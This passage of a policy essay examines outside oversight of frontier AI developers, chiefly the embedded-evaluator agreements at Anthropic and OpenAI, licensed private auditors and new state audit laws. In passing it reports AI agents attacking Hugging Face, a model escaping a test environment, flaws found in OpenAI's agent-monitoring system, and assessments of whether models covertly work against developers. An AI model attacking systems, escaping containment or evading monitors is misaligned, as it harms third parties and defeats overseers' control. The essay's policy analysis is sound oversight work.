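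That fight is also the best argument against a broad veto. An administration that had punished a company for criticising it could use safety as a pretext for blocking that company's next model. OpenAI's design avoids this danger by leaving out the veto, but that seems to give up too much when the possible harm is irreversible. A narrower veto would keep most of the benefit. Congress could list the findings that justify a block, such as that a model gives substantial help with a biological weapon despite its safeguards. It could also require written reasons, provide for a quick appeal to a court, and place the decision outside any department that buys the company's products.

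Either scheme would have to pass Congress. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes after the Democrats' gains in November 2026. But Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin suggests starting with measures that both parties already support, or attaching provisions to bills that Congress has to pass anyway.

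A bill that gave CAISI permanent legal standing, more money and a duty to publish would be a good option. It would require much less of the companies than a government power to block products would, and OpenAI has already asked for most of it. Anthropic's scheme would need the same changes, since an agency that can't finish tests on time shouldn't use them to block products.

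## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

Government testers mostly see a model shortly before its release. An evaluator who works inside the company can also study how the model behaves during training and when the company's own staff use it. The Hugging Face attack showed why this matters, since most of the agents were running a model that OpenAI used only internally. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let in embedded evaluators. No law required this, so each company chose its evaluators and negotiated what they could see and publish.

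METR, the best known of these evaluators, had earlier warned people not to mistake access for oversight. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center and examined GPT-4 before OpenAI released it. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work for Anthropic, OpenAI and others as pilots of "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures". To judge GPT-4's risks reliably, METR would have had to run experiments on the final version of the model and train that version further itself. METR was still asking companies whether they wanted a third-party evaluator.

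Much of METR's work still depends on developers' consent. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 METR reports on particular models or groups of models, and labels 12 of them partnerships. METR produced the other three without the developer's involvement, and all three covered Chinese models that anyone can download.

### Five parts of independence

An evaluator can be independent in one respect and dependent in another, so it helps to ask five separate questions:

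1. Who selects the evaluator? A company that makes the choice can pick a gentle evaluator, or decline to invite a harsh one back.
2. Who pays? An evaluator that needs the fee has a reason to keep its client happy.
3. Who sets the scope? An honest answer to a harmless question can make a company look safer than it is.
4. Who controls publication? A finding that only the company reads won't help the public or a legislator.
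5. What other business do the two share? A firm that sells the company's products, or hopes to, could lose money by criticising them.

The companies and evaluators have published enough of their terms to answer most of these questions, though the answers differ a good deal between agreements.

### Six days on site

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack was an early test of what evaluators can learn under conditions set by a company. Two METR employees carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another nonprofit. According to Mother Jones, a magazine whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, they at first had only two days on site. OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

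The three researchers had at most 18 working days on site between them to study an incident involving about 1,200 agents. In their report, they said that they had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, and that these agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details.

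Mother Jones said this was not exactly a complete study, which is fair. But extra days would have solved only part of the problem. Evaluators will probably have to use AI tools on any incident this large, and more time would mainly let them check the results by hand. Greenblatt also said that the field lacks good ways to understand what many agents are doing when they work together, and access alone won't provide them.

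The report's title calls the investigation independent, while METR calls it a partnership in a list of its own work. Both descriptions can be true, because OpenAI controlled how long the investigators could spend on site and so could limit the investigation without controlling its conclusions.

Another exercise at OpenAI that summer gave evaluators more time but the public less information. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and they worked on its devices, which stayed on the premises.

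The researchers found several vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions, so readers could not tell whether anything was missing. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. They said they expected more transparency next time.

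### From the September pledges to the October talks

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI, and within days the company endorsed "editorial independence" for them.

In private negotiations, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October, according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* and based on two unnamed people. The companies feared that embedded staff would take trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, one of the sources said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators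 had moved on.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

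The fear of leaks has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and had later probed its public-facing systems. It believes they got no sensitive information, but an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets would be a tempting target. Some of the proposed protections would still do a lot of damage. Few engineers would admit a mistake to an evaluator while a company minder listened. An evaluator limited to one company couldn't compare it with others, and would lose all of its embedded work if its relationship with that company went badly.

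According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, METR's embedded team at Anthropic works separately from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's confidential material without stopping METR from evaluating other companies.

### The agreements

Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* described three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can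 require redactions, which they can publicly challenge.

METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, which has similar publication rights but adds access much like an employee's. Six METR staff can use internal systems roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic sometimes shares those architectural details after an internal review, according to Clubic.

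OpenAI followed on 16 November with four agreements, each on a narrower subject. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model as it works), will help monitor and debug training runs.

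| Arrangement | Time and staff | Contact with employees | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with office space and company hardware | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, which METR may dispute publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Employees on an approved list; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else | Redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; extra rules for what employees say |
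| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves each staff member | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved in advance | Redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | First phase covers one training run | Within access arrangements agreed with OpenAI | Redaction of confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Embedded interpretability researchers | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Publishes findings as the work goes on, after redaction of confidential information |

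### Selection and payment

Both companies chose their evaluators. METR is unlikely to lie to please a developer, and the choice of METR, Apollo and Transluce suggests that neither company wanted automatic approval. The greater danger is that, after a bad report, a company can give the evaluator less access the following year and blame security or a change of priorities.

Mother Jones objected that OpenAI dictates different terms to each of its four assessors. Different terms can be reasonable, since a team reviewing OpenAI's tests needs different material from a team searching a training run for failures. But outsiders can't easily check whether the terms differ because the work does or because some evaluators worry OpenAI more than others.

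OpenAI also approves the individual staff whom Transluce sends. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. These checks are reasonable, but OpenAI could also cite confidentiality as a polite way to refuse a known critic. Transluce has promised to publish which requests for extra access OpenAI granted and which it declined. It could easily add how many of its staff OpenAI turned down.

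Money is less of a problem than one might expect. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, while OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace. METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments either, although companies give it access to their models and tokens to run them. In August, METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. That is roughly seven times CAISI's annual budget, though donors may be spreading the money over several years.

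Donations let METR turn down a bad contract without going bankrupt. But they can't give it access to an unreleased model, so working unpaid is weaker evidence of independence than it sounds. Mother Jones's account of the four agreements doesn't give the financial terms for Apollo or Goodfire.

### How much the evaluators can see

Many safety researchers thought OpenAI's terms fell well short of what Altman had promised. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read the Slack workspace where OpenAI staff message one another. "Imagine being an 'employee'" on those terms, she said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it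 won't be enough* (2026).

Von Arx's complaint about Slack matters because an evaluator who sees only finished documents is mostly checking the company's own account of itself. Formal documents record what a team decided to write down, often after the argument was over. Messages can show that an engineer thought a test was broken, or that a manager wanted a result by Friday.

OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set a standard for embedded evaluations and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use. Transluce and OpenAI already plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but they haven't settled the details.

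Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, took a position between the two sides. He was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily invited credible groups to do valuable work, but thought the programme clearly did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI's announcement did not mention the pledge and instead linked the assessments to the White House Accord, whose terms are much less demanding. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that the company was backing away from the pledge, but hoped he was wrong.

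The critics are right about OpenAI's pledge of employee-like access, which was specific enough to break and which OpenAI had not kept by December. But "employee-like" was never a precise standard, since an accountant and a safety researcher at the same company have very different access. METR suggested a more useful benchmark in October, when it said that evaluators should ideally have the access to code and infrastructure that "an employee studying similar questions would typically have". Anthropic's arrangement comes close to this because it gives METR the tools of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, though it mainly lacks access to the model architecture.

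OpenAI's agreement with METR also lets METR set its own priorities, decide what to search for and design its own experiments within the chosen training run, a strength often overlooked in the argument over access. METR can sample the model at different stages of training and read the records of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI chose the run, but it picked its largest one, where a bad finding would be hardest to dismiss as a problem with an old or minor model. OpenAI admitted in a footnote that the assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

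### What the evaluators can publish

A company's right to redact can be harmless or close to a veto, depending on how the contract defines confidential information. Anthropic can remove only material in narrow categories that METR also knows in advance, so METR can check whether each redaction fits a category. Under its agreement with Transluce, OpenAI can redact intellectual property and "other non-public information". This gives OpenAI much more discretion, because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public.

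Some cuts will be legitimate whatever the wording. For example, describing a flaw in a monitoring system can help someone exploit it. But a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information a company considers valuable can also be evidence of a risk. Details of how a developer trained a model, which a rival would want, may also explain why the model deceives people.

The best protection for readers is the evaluator's right to discuss the redactions. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that METR can describe Anthropic's redactions and say whether they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. Apollo and Transluce can explain how OpenAI's redactions affected their conclusions. This is an improvement on the summer's monitoring exercise, in which the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions.

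METR has worked out a sensible way to handle secret evidence. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had a version of Anthropic's risk report with five passages that the public version left out, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark where its conclusions relied on evidence that readers couldn't see, so that they would at least know when they were taking METR's word for something.

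Two of OpenAI's other restrictions are more worrying. Transluce can examine at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about any such model. After the Hugging Face attack, those results are some of the most relevant evidence, and the public report will leave them out. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is useful if the committee acts on them, but the public won't know what it was told.

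Apollo can't publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the team skipped a safety test to meet a deadline. If OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo can look for records of the test. If it finds none, it may say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

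The rule has a good purpose, because engineers can be mistaken or hold grudges, and an evaluator shouldn't publish gossip as fact. A journalist would also look for a second source, but wouldn't need it to be the subject of the story. Refusing hurts OpenAI somewhat, since readers will wonder what it wouldn't confirm, but not much if they can't learn what the question was.

An evaluator that disagrees with the company has few options. Transluce must first take a dispute over access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI. It can then escalate the dispute to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee, and can raise it with the committee directly only if that isn't enough. The committee is part of the organisation under review, though Transluce describes it as independent. METR's main recourse at Anthropic is to complain in public, which is probably stronger than Transluce's process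 when the dispute is about publication.

### Other business between the evaluator and the company

Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent, with no shares in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it, according to Clubic. In September, Anthropic said its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, the specialist AI business of the large consulting firm Accenture. That choice tests the independence rule. The planned work includes assessing what models can do and whether they behave as intended.

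Accenture and Anthropic also do a lot of business together. In December 2025 they announced a multi-year partnership, with a joint business group to bring Claude to large companies and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. Accenture is far too big to depend on Anthropic for its survival, but a report by Faculty that Claude was unsafe could hurt sales in another part of Accenture, and Faculty's staff would know that.

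Accounting firms face a version of this problem when they sell consulting to companies whose books they audit. Accenture could reduce its conflict by separating Faculty's evaluators from the Claude business and publishing how it pays them. Anthropic could also use Faculty for technical work that others can repeat, and not for the judgments that matter most to Claude's reputation.

Goodfire has a different relationship with OpenAI. Mowshowitz relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. But its assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is more a research partnership than oversight, and it would be more accurate for OpenAI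 not to list Goodfire as an independent assessor.

The nonprofits also have ties to the companies. Apollo worked with OpenAI on training models against deceptive behaviour and will now examine whether OpenAI's training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers. METR has advised developers on their safety policies. This work gives evaluators knowledge they couldn't easily get elsewhere, but it also leaves them somewhat attached to methods they helped design. If every past collaboration disqualified a group, nobody would be left to do the evaluations, so it makes sense for evaluators to disclose these ties and for someone else to examine any method they helped build.

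### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, who later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he wrote that embedded auditing would work only if auditors got employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to quietly walk back.

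In Boise State Public Radio's report, OpenAI defends the new programme and its plans to deepen it, but doesn't give a reason for the dismissals. The former employees voiced their fear after they lost their jobs, so the order of events doesn't show that OpenAI punished them for it. They may have said similar things inside the company first, or OpenAI may have dismissed them for an unrelated reason.

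The dismissals matter to evaluators whatever the reason for them. An outside team with a few weeks on site relies on insiders to tell it which records exist and which questions to ask. Korbak did this during the summer's investigation. Employees who believe, rightly or wrongly, that he lost his job over it will be more careful about what they tell the next team. The approved list makes this worse, because employees who aren't on it can't have a substantive conversation with Apollo until OpenAI has been brought in. The Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA had the same difficulty, because the company they might have embarrassed also controlled their careers.

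### Common standards for access

Evaluators who negotiate separately are in a weak position, because a company can offer each one the least it will accept. Common standards would help. The AI Evaluator Forum has published one, AEF-1, on the minimum conditions under which outside evaluators should operate. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot at OpenAI, alongside its own record of what it asked for and was refused.

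If other evaluators did the same, a reader could compare Anthropic's terms with OpenAI's without piecing them together from blog posts and press reports. But Transluce promised only to document conditions against the standard, not to meet it. The standard also works only if evaluators are willing to turn down work on poor terms. An evaluator that does so loses its access, and the company can hire a less demanding competitor and still advertise an independent review.

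METR published its own proposals on 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced their agreement. They cover three assessments:

- An alignment assessment would analyse a developer's internal incidents and ask whether training may be hiding evidence of worse misbehaviour.
- A control assessment would ask whether AI agents inside the company could get away with serious harm without anyone catching them.
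- An assessment of AI research would measure how much automation is speeding up the developer's own progress.

METR also asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would be especially valuable because they would let an employee raise a concern without telling the employer first. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quoted METR saying its report on Anthropic "will openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work".

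A company that can't veto an evaluator's report may still delay it by taking weeks over redactions, and a finding about a model loses much of its value once the company has replaced that model. A contract could limit the delay by giving the company a fixed number of days for redactions, after which the evaluator may publish everything outside the agreed categories.

### The comparison with bank examiners

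According to Clubic, when Anthropic announced METR's access, it repeated Amodei's comparison with the federal examiners who work inside large banks but acknowledged that the parallel is imperfect. The comparison holds in one respect, because periodic visits to a bank or an AI company would miss most of what matters.

METR's team is much smaller than the teams of examiners assigned to large banks, which also have decades of established procedure. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, one of several vendors who commented in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its capacity just keeping up with the documents that employee-level access provides. He still prefers the arrangement to nothing and thinks the real test is whether Anthropic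 will admit more evaluators as its models improve.

The difference in legal power is bigger still:

| | Federal bank examiner | Embedded AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The government assigns the examiner | The company invites the evaluator |
| Payment | Banks pay compulsory fees to some agencies but can't withhold them | METR and Transluce take no fee, but rely on the company for access |
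| Scope | The law allows examiners to look into all of a bank's affairs and question officers under oath | The agreement sets the limits |
| Publication | Examination reports are confidential | The evaluator can publish, subject to redactions |
| Consequences | The agency can issue orders, impose fines and remove executives | The evaluator can criticise the company or leave |

The row on payment suggests that a fee does little harm when the payer can neither choose the examiner nor stop paying. Banks have long funded much of their own supervision on that basis. AI companies could fund evaluators the same way, through a levy, so that evaluators would no longer rely on donors and would not be paid directly by the companies they evaluate.

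METR is freer to publish its findings than a bank examiner is. Bank examiners can work with secret reports because their agencies can act on them. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, so embarrassing the company is almost the only pressure it has. A company's right to redact reports, which would hardly matter in banking, can therefore take away most of an AI evaluator's influence.

Legal powers don't guarantee that problems get fixed either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors hadn't done enough to make the bank fix its problems. They had the authority to require changes but moved too slowly. METR could be just as diligent in finding problems, but it has no authority to make a company fix them.

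An AI company can also end the arrangement, which a bank can't. Anthropic's commitment is voluntary, and the company has already rewritten one major safety promise this year. If METR found something that could cost Anthropic months of sales, the company would have to decide whether to keep the evaluators for another year. It might well keep them, because dismissing them after a bad report would look terrible. That protects a famous evaluator, whose departure would make the news, much more than a small one in the lowest tier that still needs approval to publish.

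## Licensed private auditors

A company that dislikes what METR finds can decline to invite it back. Under a licensing system, a government would decide who is qualified to audit AI developers. The strictest version would also require every developer to use a licensed auditor, so a developer could change auditors but couldn't go without one. California and Illinois both passed laws on AI auditing in 2026, but both let the company under audit choose its auditor.

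### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, give the fullest account of an idea they first published in 2019. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies. Their scheme has five steps:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety.
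2. It licenses several private regulators, which can be businesses or nonprofits, once they show that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. It requires each company to buy regulatory services from one of them.
4. The private regulator sets requirements for its clients, monitors them and penalises violations. Its authority comes partly from the contract and partly from the government.
5. The government audits the private regulators, and can suspend or revoke the licence of one that performs badly.

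A private regulator therefore does more than an auditor, because it writes rules as well as checking compliance.

Hadfield and Clark propose a scheme to fix two problems. Legislatures and agencies struggle to turn a goal such as "safe" into technical requirements before the technology changes. Governments often respond by leaving the details to industry, so nobody accountable to voters decides how much risk is acceptable. Under the scheme, elected governments would set the goals and private firms would compete to find ways of meeting them.

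They also hope a guaranteed market would attract investment in tools for regulating AI, such as software that automatically searches for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. They doubt governments would build such tools even if they could hire the engineers, because the public sector isn't set up to take that sort of risk. UK AISI's testing record suggests this is too pessimistic, though few governments have a similar institute.

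Their most detailed example is a rule against models that help terrorists make biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer needed a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A panel of experts would license companies whose tests justified "high confidence" that a model gave no such help. The panel would define high confidence and revise the definition as testing methods improved.

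The example also shows that the scheme is weakest when the harm is rare. Car accidents are common enough that a government could soon tell a good private regulator of cars from a bad one by counting them. But biological attacks are so rare that an excellent private regulator and a careless one would probably both have a perfect record for years. The panel would have to judge their methods instead of outcomes, and for that it would need much the same expertise as the firms it licensed. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still have to hire more experts of their own.

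Licensing private regulators would also do little to reduce the number of organizations a government has to supervise at the frontier. Hadfield and Clark point out that a government might supervise five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies, but there are so few American frontier developers that the government could end up with as many regulators to supervise as companies. They acknowledge that competition between regulators is hard to sustain when only two or three companies build a given type of AI. Their model seems to fit the many businesses that use AI in banking or hiring better than the few that train frontier models.

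Licensing private regulators has one attraction for frontier developers, which sell the same model in many countries. Several governments could license the same regulator, each for its own reasons, so a company could satisfy all of them through a single contract. The United States and China, for example, wouldn't have to agree on a technical standard first.

### Ball's optional version

Ball drew heavily on Hadfield and Clark's idea but made participation optional for developers. A government commission would license private bodies, which would publish standards and audit each participating developer once a year. Developers that passed would get a safe harbour from tort claims (civil lawsuits over harm) when other people misused their models. If a customer used a certified model to defraud pensioners, for instance, the pensioners could sue the customer but not the developer.

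The protection wouldn't cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or harm from the developer's own use of a model. Ball's example of such harm is a model that escapes from a test environment and harms other people, which is close to what happened to Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI could have been sued over that attack even if it had held a certificate.

Ball gives several reasons for trading liability for oversight:

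- Providers of other basic technologies already have similar protection. Nobody can sue a phone company because a fraudster used the phone.
- Without it, judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first safety standards, on whatever topics the first lawsuits happened to raise. One bad ruling could set American developers back by months in their competition with China.
- Victims tend to sue whoever has the most money. Manus, an AI agent sold by a Chinese startup, used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. Had it caused harm, Anthropic would have been the easiest target however little it was to blame.

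The comparison with phones is the weakest of these. A developer can train its model to refuse fraudulent requests and can watch for customers who keep making them, whereas a phone company can't refuse to carry a fraudulent sentence. Developers have more control over misuse, so it is reasonable to expect more of them. A complete safe harbour would also give a developer little financial reason to exceed its certifier's standard.

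Ball offers weaker versions of the safe harbour. It could apply only up to a set amount of damage, such as $500 million. Or certification could create a rebuttable presumption, under which a court assumes that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise. Ball prefers full protection because some companies might not join if they were offered less. The presumption still seems better, because a victim who could show that the audit missed something obvious would keep the right to compensation.

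Ball wants the scheme to be optional partly on principle. Some people think ordinary liability already controls the risks with less interference, and he wants companies to test this by choosing between the two systems. But a company's choice would show which system was cheaper for it, and the cheaper one may not be safer for everyone else. The choice would also depend on how often courts held developers responsible for misuse. If they rarely did, the safe harbour would be worth little and few companies would join. If they often did, most would join, and many more victims would lose a claim they would otherwise have won.

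A company with something to hide could also decline to join a voluntary scheme and risk losing in court. Hadfield and Clark's compulsory version avoids this if a legislature is willing to impose it.

### Shopping for a lenient auditor

The most serious objection to both schemes is that companies able to choose their auditor may choose the least thorough one. Hadfield and Clark say that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because the government would revoke the licence of any that failed to achieve the required outcome. That works only if the government can judge their quality. If it can't, auditors can most easily keep their prices low and their audits convenient by overlooking problems.

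An example with invented numbers shows how strong the temptation can be. An auditor earns $2 million a year from a client and weights each next year at 0.9, so that $1 next year is worth 90 cents today. The client stays with probability 0.9 after a lenient audit and 0.4 after a strict one. If p is the chance that the client stays, the contract's value V is this year's fee plus the discounted value of having the same contract next year:

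V = 2 + 0.9 × p × V, which gives V = 2/(1 − 0.9p)

| | Lenient auditor | Strict auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the client stays each year | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Value of the contract | 2/(1 − 0.81) = $10.5 million | 2/(1 − 0.36) = $3.1 million |

Leniency is therefore worth about $7.4 million to the auditor. If the chance of exposure is 10 percent, the penalty has to exceed $7.4 million ÷ 0.1, or about $74 million (37 years of fees), for strictness to be more profitable.

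Losing its licence would cost the auditor much less than that. With one client, it would lose at most a contract worth $10.5 million, so the chance of exposure would have to be above 70 percent to deter it from being lenient. More clients wouldn't help if the auditor was lenient with all of them, because its gain would grow as fast as its potential loss. If it was lenient with one client and strict with the rest, it would need at least 21 other clients before the risk to its licence outweighed the gain, and the United States doesn't have that many frontier developers.

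The example leaves out professional pride and clients who want a strict audit because their own customers or insurers will believe it. If clients stay with a strict auditor 80 percent of the time, the contract is worth $7.1 million to that auditor, and the penalty has to exceed only about $34 million. That is much lower than before, but still far more than most regulators would impose on a small firm over one bad report.

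Hadfield and Clark take the danger seriously. They give two cautionary examples, the Boeing 737 MAX and the credit rating agencies, whose ratings of risky mortgage securities contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. The issuers of those securities chose and paid the agencies. The agencies had no formal government oversight and were largely protected from liability for mistaken ratings, so they had little to lose by rating generously.

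Hadfield and Clark answer in part that auditors would watch each other and expose rivals that cheated to win business. Auditors would have a motive to do this, but they rarely see the evidence behind a competitor's report, and in AI much of that evidence would be confidential.

Ball's answer is that if the commission revoked a private body's licence, every company that body had certified would lose the safe harbour. In his example, Companies A and B both use a lenient certifier, and Company B's model causes a major harm. If the commission then revokes the certifier's licence, Company A loses its protection too, so both companies have a reason to avoid certifiers known to be lenient.

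This is ingenious, but its effect depends on the details. If revocation applied only to future misuse, Company A could move to another certifier and lose very little. The threat is also weakest where it matters most, when all the leading developers use the same lax certifier. Revoking its licence would expose the whole industry to lawsuits at once, and a government worried about China would be very reluctant to do that. Companies might realise this and choose the same certifier for protection.

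Heavier penalties and better detection both help. In the example, raising the chance of exposure from 10 to 50 percent cuts the necessary penalty from $74 million to about $15 million. The most direct remedy is to stop the client's opinion from affecting the auditor's income. If the government assigned the auditor for a fixed three-year term, the contract would be worth about $5.4 million ($2 million + $1.8 million + $1.62 million) whether the auditor was strict or lenient. Even a small risk of punishment would then give the auditor a reason to be honest.

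### An experiment with pollution auditors in India

Economists have tested this remedy in a different industry. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required factories with a high potential to pollute to have a private auditor measure their emissions each year and report to the environmental regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors.

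The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 factories, and randomly selected about half of them for a new system. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff visited a random sample of the factories soon after the audit and measured the same pollutants again.
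- In the second year, auditors earned more if these re-checks showed that their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), whereas the re-checks showed that 59 percent did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit.

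Factories under the new system also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, a moderate improvement relative to how widely factories' emissions normally vary. Most of it came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one. This is the most useful finding for AI policy because it suggests that the problem was how factories hired auditors rather than a shortage of honest people, so character references and codes of ethics would not have solved it.

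The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show exactly how much each contributed. It also had two advantages that an AI audit would lack. A smokestack reading has a right answer, which a second team can check with the same equipment. Gujarat's regulator could also close a factory or have its water and electricity cut off, so an honest report could have serious consequences.

Still, most of the design could carry over. A levy on AI developers, like the one on banks, could pay for the audits, and a state agency could assign auditors from a list of qualified firms. Assigning a new auditor every year would be wasteful, because each might need months to learn how a company trains and monitors its models. A fixed term of several years with no renewal would keep most of the benefit. To re-check the audits, a second team could repeat a sample of the tests on a saved copy of the same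 model and read the evidence behind a sample of the auditor's conclusions. CAISI has the skills to do this but would need more money.

### Three state laws

Illinois has the strictest of the new American laws. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, after it passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The law requires an independent audit every year, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York.

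The duty applies to large frontier developers, defined as those that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. According to DLA Piper (2026), each must hire a third party to audit its compliance with the part of the law on safety frameworks, and the auditor must report any failure to comply. Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026) reported that companies must publish a suitably redacted version of the report and send copies to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. They must keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years.

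The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a safety framework and an audit begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The state can impose civil penalties for violations, but members of the public can't sue under the law.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on 9 September 2026. Unlike the Illinois law, they regulate auditors and don't require any developer to hire one.

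Senate Bill 813 began as something close to Ball's proposal. BillTrack50's *CA SB813* (2025) summarises a version in which the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, for renewable three-year terms. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2026) describes a legal presumption that could have protected the developers of certified models in civil cases. The legislature later removed the presumption. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), says only that an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

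The remaining scheme is a voluntary mark of quality for auditors. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending or removing them. The criteria must cover an auditor's technical expertise and its independence from the companies it assesses. Each designated organisation must report annually on its methods and any changes to its funding, but the law doesn't require it to publish its findings on any company.

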